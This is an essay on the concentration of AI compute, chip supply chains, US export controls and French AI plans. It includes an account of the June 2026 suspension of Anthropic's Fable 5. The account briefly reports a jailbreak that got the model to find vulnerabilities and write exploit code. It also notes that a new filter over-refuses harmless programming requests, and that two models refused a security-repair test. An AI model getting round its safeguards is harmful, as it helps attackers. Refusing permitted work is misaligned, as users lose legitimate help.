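The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. What share of the world's compute that represents depends on how long chips take to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the developers used 51%. Epoch AI judged in May that they probably used less than half. That judgement left out the chips on which Microsoft and other cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5% of the world total.

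A great deal of AI compute goes to uses other than training or running the best-known chatbots. Meta and Google use much of theirs to choose which posts and advertisements people see. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Smaller developers, open-weight models, robotics and biology also use some AI compute.

Compute use is becoming more concentrated, though. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. This shows how quickly a modest difference in growth rates could change who uses the world's compute, but it is not a forecast, because chip factories might not keep up.

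For Mensch's worry about the off button, who owns computing capacity matters more than who uses it. Anthropic rents capacity from Google, a competitor. In 2026 it also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from another competitor, SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI. The price is up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Competition among frontier developers thus depends partly on rivals' willingness to lease to one another. The rent gives SpaceX a strong reason not to cut Anthropic off, but SpaceX could raise the price, or decide at the end of the lease that it needs the chips itself.

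### Shares by country

All five hyperscalers are American, so American companies owned at least 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, though some of it is in other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips went, regardless of who owns them. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The two figures measure different things, so the similarity between 71% and 72% is a coincidence. A Google data centre in Belgium counts only towards the first, while a French company's chips in Texas count only towards the second.

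China's share of the world's compute depends heavily on the unit of measurement. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, measured in calculations per second, which was less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses the same data but puts China at 11.5% because it measures electrical power in gigawatts. The shares differ because Chinese-owned chips draw more electricity for the same work. By these figures, they do only about 40% as many calculations per watt as everybody else's.

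Gigawatts are the right measure for planning power stations, and calculations per second are the right measure for estimating how large a model China could train. China looks twice as close to the United States when measured by power as it does when measured by computing capacity, so it helps to check which unit a national share is based on.

The 5% figure excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Adding that amount would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%, close to the customs-based figure. Epoch AI notes that its smuggling estimate leaves out computing time that Chinese companies rent from foreign data centres, which is generally legal. These companies can therefore use more compute than they own, but nobody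 has established how much more.

Europe's share was about 5% in early 2026, measured in power. Analysts had put it at 6% or 7% a year earlier, so it probably fell between the Paris and New Delhi summits even as Europe built more, though different methods may explain part of the drop. India, the other partner for which Macron was speaking, had 38,000 state-funded GPUs, which he praised. They would come to about 0.2% of the world total even if each one matched an H100.

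### Putting a number on it

Economists and competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's market share. If $s_i$ is the percentage share of firm $i$,

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

A monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$. Ten equal firms score $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a market with one very large firm and many small ones scores higher than a market with the same number of equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 and moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800.

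The shares above are enough to work out a minimum for the ownership of AI compute. Google had about 25% and Meta about 10%. The five hyperscalers had 71%, which leaves 36% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the shares are equal, so assume 12% each. Then assume that the remaining 29% of the market is spread among so many tiny owners that their squares add almost nothing:

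$$25^2 + 10^2 + 3 \times 12^2 = 625 + 100 + 432 = 1{,}157$$

The true figure must be higher, because the three companies' shares are unequal and some of the other owners are not tiny. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest, had about 4%. But the figure cannot be much higher. Even if Microsoft owned as much as Google, Amazon had the remaining 11%, Oracle had nothing, and every other owner was as big as CoreWeave, the index would be only about 1,600. Ownership of AI compute is moderately concentrated by the American standard, about as concentrated as a market split equally among seven or eight firms.

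The ownership figures are less alarming than the talk in New Delhi suggests, but a competition lawyer would object to defining the market by who owns the chips. Meta does not rent out its chips, so a French start-up cannot use it as a supplier. Google keeps a large part of its own for internal use. The market for renting AI compute is therefore narrower than the ownership figures imply, and almost certainly more concentrated.

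For countries, the same sum of squares is at least $72^2 + 10^2 = 5{,}284$, because the United States has 72% of compute and China has 10%. That is more than four times the minimum for companies. The index was not designed for comparing countries, and the American threshold has no meaning here. Still, the result supports Guterres and Modi more than Mensch, because there are several large owners of compute to choose from but nearly all of them are in one country.

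Voting rights are better evidence than chips of whether AI is controlled by "a few billionaires", as Guterres put it. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a majority at Alphabet, which owns Google. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, so three people have voting control of the companies that own that third. No founder has a majority at Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, so control there is more dispersed and Guterres's phrase fits much less well.

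### Falling prices and open-weight rivals

The price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what a model can do, has fallen very fast. If AI were as concentrated as Mensch feared, one would expect the leading companies to have kept prices higher and taken more of the gain for themselves. The fall is strong evidence against the claim that these companies can already charge whatever they like.

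This evidence is about a fixed level of capability, though, and customers often want the newest one. The hospital in Lyon benefits fully, because a model good enough for discharge letters in 2025 will still be good enough in 2027. A software company whose competitors have just adopted the latest coding agent cannot wait a year for the price to drop. Hourly GPU rental prices also rose for a time, by about 30% in early 2026, when supply was tight, probably mainly because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better software and chips can make each answer cheaper while hardware owners gain bargaining power.

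Open-weight models also limit how much developers can charge. The best ones, most of them Chinese, are only some months behind the best closed models. A developer that raised its prices steeply would soon lose customers to a rival whose model anyone can download, at least for work that doesn't need the best model. Mensch's remedy is therefore already having some of the effect he wanted, but so far it has done less to spread the income. China's six leading AI firms, several of which publish open-weight models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

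Cheaper answers and free models do not change where the chips are. A country that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on rented American machines has more models to choose from than before, but it still rents the machines from the same companies.

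## How chips turn into political and economic power

In New Delhi, Macron said that GPUs and chips were now "directly translated" into geopolitical and macroeconomic terms, but he did not explain how. The geopolitical power of chips depends on whether somebody can refuse to supply a customer and how long the customer would need to find a replacement. A small supplier that nobody can replace therefore has much more of this power than a large one with many rivals. Chips also have macroeconomic effects because American companies now invest so much in AI that their spending affects growth, borrowing and share prices, including in countries that build no AI themselves.

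### From a design in California to a rented server

Nvidia, in California, designs the GPU behind the Lyon hospital's chatbot but owns no chip factories. Developers have written code for its programming software, CUDA, since 2007, which keeps many of them from leaving Nvidia. AMD sells comparable chips, and Google and Amazon design their own, so a frontier developer with enough engineers can move work elsewhere. All of these alternatives are American, though. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, told Gerut for *‘Getting control where we can’* (2026).

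TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the chip by printing circuits onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer. Lithography machines project each pattern with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, for around €200 million each. Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, the tin gives off EUV light, and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss focus it.

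The processor also needs fast memory beside it to hold the model's parameters while it works. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Once the memory and the processor are in one package, a server maker builds them into a machine, which a hyperscaler installs in a data centre and rents out.

| Stage | Who could withhold supply | Substitute | Rough time to replace |
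| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia, the US government | AMD, Google or Amazon; Huawei in China | Months to switch; three years or more for a new design |
| EUV lithography | ASML, the Dutch and US governments | None on sale | Ten years or more |
| Manufacture | TSMC, the Taiwanese and US governments | Samsung or Intel, in smaller volumes | One to two years to move a design; four or more for a new factory |
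| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and their governments | The other two suppliers | A year or more if they are sold out |
| Data centre | The owner, the electricity grid | Another site | One to three years |
| Cloud service | The hyperscaler, the US government | Another cloud, or the customer's own machines | Days to months |

These times are estimates based on comparable projects. TSMC, for instance, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and did not begin volume production there until late 2024, even though it had money, experience and the American government's support.

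The United States can intervene at almost every stage because of its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, which practically every advanced chip factory uses. In 2020 the US government applied the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, so the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the following year, partly because of the restrictions and partly because it had sold one of its phone brands.

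### Europe's hold on lithography

ASML is Europe's one strong position in this chain. The company took about two decades to turn EUV from a research project into a machine that factories could rely on. China has been trying to catch up, with heavy state support. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

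Europe would still find this position hard to use against the United States. If ASML stopped selling to TSMC, the machines already in Taiwan would keep running, so the first effect would be slower growth in chip production. To do more damage, ASML would have to withdraw its engineers and spare parts too, and European companies would then run short of chips like everybody else. The light source also comes from ASML's factory in San Diego, which gives Washington leverage over the machine's production. The Dutch government licenses these exports, so it would make the decision rather than Macron or the European Commission.

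So far the Netherlands has used this power only as Washington wanted. It has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023, under American pressure, it began to restrict the best of the older machines. ASML complied at some cost, since China still accounted for about a third of its machine sales in 2025.

China also has leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets and motors of precision machinery. It announced sweeping controls on these metals in October 2025 and suspended the controls a month later, after a deal with Trump. When the G7 met in Evian, France, in June 2026, Fortune (2026) described the group as anxious about relying on both Chinese supply chains and American AI.

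### American controls on chips

The United States began to restrict AI chips as a class in October 2022, when President Biden's Commerce Department barred exports to China of the most capable GPUs and much of the equipment for making them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that some commentators saw this as an attempt at "choking off" Chinese AI, comparable to the containment of the Soviet Union.

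The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance. This is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

The 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that also exchanged data with each other very quickly. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which was about as powerful as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models on it. The department closed this loophole a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

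In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with the "diffusion rule". Eighteen allies, including France, could buy nearly as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India and several EU members such as Poland and Portugal, faced a national cap for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 H100s, although approved American hyperscalers could build data centres outside the cap. India's 38,000 state-funded GPUs would have come close to the cap if all of them had been H100s. Washington would thus have given France and India, Macron's two model countries, very different access to the same chips.

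The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Its policy on chip sales to China was less consistent. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, which cost the company $4.5 billion in unsold stock and broken commitments. By August it was granting licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which scores as high as the H100 and has more memory, for a 25% share. A January 2026 rule required case-by-case review of such chips and limited sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States. Nvidia still could not sell its newest chips to China.

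The export controls have slowed China but not stopped it. Epoch AI estimates that China's share of the world's computing power has fallen over time. But during 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, mainly because the H20 restrictions interrupted Nvidia's official exports. Controls that last for years give the restricted country time and a protected market to build a substitute.

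### The order of 12 June 2026

Until June 2026, a foreign customer that bought no GPUs, such as the hospital in Lyon, could assume that export controls did not affect it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

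Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by midnight. Older Claude models stayed available.

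The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its results are specific enough for others to check. If they are right, the order blocked foreign attackers only from capabilities they could already get by downloading a free model.

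How the report reached the government is disputed. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced the order to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, would not confirm the call to members of Congress. In testimony reported by S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the center has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency recall.

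The government has not published the order. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such "is-informed" letters about chips and chip equipment bound for China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

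It is legally unclear whether anything was exported, because users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never its parameters. An essay in the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the government could have tried to control the answers, but that the letter named the models themselves. The government could also have put the models on its public list of controlled technology, as Biden's diffusion rule would have done for the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped that rule, then went further a year later with a private letter.

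The events of that evening suggest that export controls can work without a physical chokepoint, although R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that they need one, such as a crate of chips with serial numbers. When a model runs only on its developer's orders, the developer is an effective chokepoint. Access to this model was cut off in hours, whereas controls on chips take months or years to have much effect. But the government could not block only foreigners, so it had to cut off Americans as well.

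The two sides negotiated for the next two and a half weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, provide staff and compute for testing, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

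### Who lost access abroad

Every foreign user lost access to the two models, including those in allied countries. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, who wrote that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. The British government's own AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But the model had been public for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it. A hospital that had just switched its chatbot to Fable 5 could have gone back to an older Claude model, which would still have written good discharge letters.

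Mythos 5 was the more serious loss, because a bank or power company looking for security flaws in its own software had no equally good substitute. Foreigners also waited longer for it than Americans did. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported on 1 July that only approved organisations based in the United States had regained access. Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the government.

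The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, treated the order as a continuation of the chip controls. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that Washington wanted to prevent another DeepSeek by keeping Chinese laboratories from training cheaper models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation. Hindering distillation may have been a welcome side effect, but it does not explain the order well. Washington restored Fable 5 to users worldwide after Anthropic improved a filter against hacking, which does nothing to stop distillation.

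The Council had a stronger case when it cited precedents. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela to comply with an order from Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. Those measures targeted a hostile government and one named person, whereas the target in June 2026 was everyone without an American passport.

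### What Macron meant in Nice

Two days after the directive, Macron spoke in Nice about the temptation to close up AI models. His full sentence, quoted in the Tribune, begins "In recent days we have seen" and ends with the temptation "to stop any cooperation". He named no company or country, but he probably meant the directive, which had just stopped cooperation for every foreigner at once. He could conceivably have meant Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asked developers to show the government their best models up to 30 days before release, or Anthropic's own decision to keep Mythos 5 for selected partners, but neither of those stopped cooperation.

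His remarks three days later make it nearly certain that he meant the Anthropic case. Speaking at the G7 summit in Evian, he said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist". WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that he forcefully urged the United States not to keep such AI to itself. He warned that American companies might lose value if access to their products could be turned off like a light switch. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

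Macron had praised "open models for the greater good" in Nice, but in Evian he wanted democracies to share the best models and keep them from authoritarian governments. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei discussed giving "trusted partners" access. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that these partners could be countries or companies, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also asked for access. Models would still be a tool of power under such a scheme, and France would be among those holding it.

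### The weight of AI in the economy

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The total is about 2.3% of the roughly $32 trillion American economy. The increase alone is about 1%, a large contribution from four companies in an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year.

The true contribution to growth is smaller. Some of the money is spent abroad or on warehouses, and national accounts subtract imports, so a GPU made in Taiwan adds little to American output when a hyperscaler buys it. Estimates vary with how economists treat these details. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used different categories and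 a slightly longer period and got 39%. Even if the lower figure is right, a sudden halt in AI spending would be a problem for the whole economy.

Much of the money ends up with Nvidia. On 17 November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with 93% coming from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. A hardware company can earn margins like that only if its customers have few good alternatives or cannot wait for them.

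The customers increasingly borrow to pay. According to Reuters, the Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to rent machines containing that maker's chips. Each company's accounts then look healthy as long as the other's do. If the developer's revenue disappoints, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment, and the data centre's lenders may not get their money back.

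British and French savers are exposed to an American AI crash even if they own no AI shares directly. Many pension funds follow the main index of developed-country shares, and American shares make up around 70% of it. The Bank thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures. This is the best example of Macron's "sometimes for the worst", because France could lose money in a crash without having had any say in the investment.

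### Company size and state power

The growth of big tech strengthens the United States only when the companies and the government want the same thing. They often do, such as when both want foreigners to buy American AI, which is the aim of Washington's American AI Exports Program.

The interests of chip companies and the US government conflict when the government wants to block sales that a company wants to make. Nvidia lobbied hard to keep its Chinese customers. It lost in April 2025 but had largely won by the end of the year, although the government took a share of the proceeds. Nvidia's importance to the economy probably helped it, and the government ended up with weaker export controls than it had started with.

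In the June case the government clearly had the power. Anthropic, which had the technical means to switch the models off, thought the order was a mistake but obeyed within hours. The heads of Nvidia and Adobe also lobbied for the models' return, according to a Reuters report that Tom's Hardware cites. The models came back only after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made its promises. If Nolan's account is right, Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, did influence the outcome by taking its concerns to the White House.

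Some observers doubted that security was the real motive. Trump had called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke", and a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected revenge for the company's attempt to limit military uses of Claude. OpenAI had no such feud, yet on 26 June it agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to customers the government had vetted, which suggests that revenge was not the whole explanation. OpenAI said it did not think this should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for such cases without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary in name only.

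Such restrictions also have drawbacks for the United States. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told The Verge that American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign providers of open-weight models. Within days of the order, the French government said it was replacing the American firm Palantir with a French company, ChapsVision, at its domestic intelligence agency. It was replying to a question from Albertini (2026), a member of the National Assembly. RANE thought the restrictions might help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

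American power over AI depends less on how large the companies are than on which government can give them orders. ASML's 2025 revenue, about €33 billion, was roughly a third of Nvidia's in a single quarter of 2026, yet ASML is much harder to replace. Anthropic owned almost none of the hardware it used, yet Washington could still cut off its foreign customers in an evening. The French AI and Digital Council concluded that data centres on French soil might help Paris in negotiations but would not prevent Washington from shutting down an American service that runs in them.

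## The French and Indian plans for independence

The American order of June 2026 gave French hospitals and banks a practical reason to want AI that the US government could not switch off. Macron had described an alternative in New Delhi four months earlier, in which Europe would build large language models, India would build small ones, and both would have the necessary computing capacity, engineers and money. Most of what he listed exists or is on the way. But several of his figures were wrong, much of the money is foreign, and American companies supply nearly all the chips.

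### Mistral

Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Macron's €12 billion valuation figure came from a funding round in September 2025, when ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion, and its valuation nearly doubled to more than €21 billion (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026). Mistral called it the largest equity round that any European technology company had completed (*Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). At about $3.5 billion, the round would cover less than two days of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026.

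In Digital Watch's transcript, Macron also credits Mistral with "over a million major clients". That cannot be right, and the transcription software may have garbled the figure. Mistral said in September that it had a little over 125 large enterprise clients, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC.

Mistral also wants to own the machines its models run on. The Swedish data centre Macron mentioned is a €1.2 billion project due to open in 2027. Koyeb, the cloud company Mistral bought, makes software that lets developers run applications without managing servers. Gerut reported in June that Mistral expected to have 50 megawatts of its own computing capacity that summer. Macron's "actual European AI cloud" is therefore real but small, at about 2.5% of the 2 gigawatts of AI capacity that Europe 2031 expects in all of Europe by the end of 2026.

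Mistral released its best model, Large 4, in October 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave the preview version 38 points on an index that combines many tests. That ranked it 64th out of 225 models, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026). It was the best model from outside the United States and China, but Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, found that it trailed open-weight models from four Chinese companies: Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

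Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis revised the index so that 60% of the tests have private questions or answers. Large 4 dropped to 25 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and no human checked before publication. A dozen models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points. Their developers may have tuned them to the public tests, or the new tests may cover skills the models lack. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight ones widened from 12 points to 26.

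Mistral kept training Large 4 and published its weights at the end of October. Mistral reported that the model by then matched the best Chinese open-weight model on an index of coding tests and used 47% fewer tokens (pieces of text) per task. In blind comparisons that Mistral commissioned, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's 78% of the time, and Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's strongest model. Large 4 did get the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing and repairing security flaws, but Mistral acknowledged that this was partly because Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused to do the task. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) called Large 4 "mid-pack", which seems fair.

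Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is selling Large 4 to customers who worry about being cut off and so may prefer a mid-ranking model to the best one. But the hospital in Lyon could just as easily download a better Chinese model and keep it, so Mistral's advantage over its Chinese rivals depends on how much customers care about where a model comes from.

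### The €109 billion and what followed

Macron told the New Delhi audience that France had announced "$109 billion" in AI investments a year earlier. The pledges were in euros, and Voice&Data also reports his figure in dollars, so he probably misspoke. In the official text of his Paris speech, he says "109 billion euro" in English and describes it in French as private investment, both foreign and domestic. At the February 2026 exchange rate, €109 billion was nearly $129 billion, so his figure was about $20 billion too low.

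He also said in Paris that the sum was "at the right scale" compared with recent American announcements, meaning Stargate. The comparison was fair at the time, since Stargate's $500 billion was less than five times the French total and the American economy is about nine times as large as the French one. But Stargate was one project among many, and the four largest American spenders now plan to invest as much as all the French pledges combined about every nine weeks.

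At the end of May 2026, SoftBank promised up to €75 billion for 5 gigawatts of data centres in France. The first phase would cost about €45 billion and provide 3.1 gigawatts in Hauts-de-France, in the north. The plan was the centrepiece of that year's Choose France, an annual summit where Macron courts foreign companies. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the summit's total at €93 billion for 71 projects and about 15,600 jobs. If that total includes all of SoftBank's money, the other 70 projects share €18 billion. The total is about €6 million per job, because data centres need few staff once they are running.

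Stan reported that Macron won the SoftBank deal partly by texting SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son. Modi secured Amazon's $48 billion for India after meeting its chief executive, Andy Jassy. Such personal attention can speed up permits and grid connections, which investors care about a great deal. Both leaders had spoken against domination and monopoly in New Delhi, but they spent the following months asking very large technology investors for more investment.

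In New Delhi, Macron said that France was delivering the Paris projects, with "58 billion in 2025". Voice&Data took this to be €58 billion of funding, but it cannot be the cost of data centres that are already running. At the roughly €15 billion per gigawatt that SoftBank expects to pay, €58 billion would build almost 4 gigawatts, twice what Europe 2031 forecasts for the whole of Europe by the end of 2026.

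But SoftBank's price is too low to include the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the full cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion. Even at that price, €58 billion would pay for more than a gigawatt, which is over half of Europe's AI capacity, and most of that capacity is in the Nordic countries. The €58 billion is therefore more likely to be the value of projects that had secured a site, a permit or financing by the end of 2025.

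Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have almost 21 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2031 and that France will have 37% of it, nearly 8 gigawatts. That would make France the largest host in Europe, as Macron hopes. But the forecast assumes companies will build most of what they have announced, and Europe 2031 warns that some sites may never open.

Macron also overstated the European plan. He said that €200 billion "have been committed", but the European Commission had announced in February 2025 only that it wanted to mobilise that amount, with €150 billion to come from private companies and €50 billion from public sources. Of this, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. No gigafactory was running when he spoke.

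Alice Recoque, the supercomputer he mentioned next, is a firmer commitment. France is sharing it with the Netherlands and Greece, and it will cost about €550 million, including several years of operation. It is an exascale computer, able to do a billion billion calculations per second at the high precision needed for climate models and physics. Researchers and start-ups will also be able to train AI models on it. The French company Eviden is building it, mostly with chips from AMD, an American company.

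### Who supplies the money, the chips and the customers

The table covers the main French projects, including several from the original €109 billion. Brookfield is a Canadian asset manager, MGX is an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, and Iliad is a French telecoms group.

| Project | Money | Chips | Customers | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emirati campus near Paris, €30–50 billion | MGX, with the French state bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia | Nvidia | Mistral; others unknown | First capacity planned for 2028 |
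| Brookfield, €20 billion | Canadian | Tenants' choice, probably American | Cloud companies and AI developers | In development |
| SoftBank, up to €75 billion | Japanese, with borrowing likely | Tenants' choice, probably American | Unknown | Announced in May 2026 |
| Iliad, €3 billion | French | Nvidia | Clients of its cloud company, Scaleway | Partly running |
| Mistral's data centres | European, American and Asian | Nvidia | Mistral and its clients | Running and expanding |
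| Alice Recoque, about €550 million | EU, French, Dutch and Greek public money | Mostly AMD | Researchers, public bodies and start-ups | Under construction |

The Emirati and Brookfield pledges total €50 billion to €70 billion, or roughly half to two-thirds of the €109 billion. Mistral's shareholders include Nvidia, BlackRock and several American venture capital firms, as well as ASML, Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. France is therefore drawing on investors from many countries, and no single one could stop the whole programme.

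The chips column varies far less. In Paris, Macron promised partnerships with American and Asian manufacturers to make more chips in France, but a chip made there to an American design would still be subject to American export controls. Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, told Gerut it was too early for the company to design its own chips. He said Mistral would probably use a European chip if somebody made a great one, and that until then the aim was "getting control where we can".

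The rest of the table matters less for independence than it may seem. France would lose a project if MGX withdrew before construction began, but after that the building and its power line would still be in France, under French law, and another investor could buy them. The foreign owner of a building therefore has much less power over a country than the only supplier of something it needs every few years. This is the best argument for Macron's reply that Emirati money is "intelligent convergence" and not dependency.

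Convergence is less reassuring when it comes to who runs the machines. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a partnership in the Emirates between Microsoft and G42, a technology group close to the state. G42 keeps the buildings and equipment, while Microsoft operates the cloud service and handles compliance, so an American company controls many decisions about security and governance. SoftBank's French sites could end up the same way, since SoftBank is one of the largest shareholders in OpenAI, which would be an obvious tenant. A data centre running American models would bring France rent and taxes but little autonomy.

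France has the most influence over customers. In Paris, Macron urged European companies to "buy European", pointing out that the Americans, Chinese and Indians already prefer a good product made at home. That day he also welcomed an agreement between Mistral and the owner of Peugeot and Citroën. Steady European orders would help Mistral more than another foreign data centre, because the revenue would pay for research and the customers would learn to work without an American model.

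The plans spread France's financial dependence across more countries and reduce its dependence on American models and cloud services. They hardly change its dependence on American chips, although the GPUs already installed would keep working for years after an embargo, giving France some time to negotiate or find a substitute.

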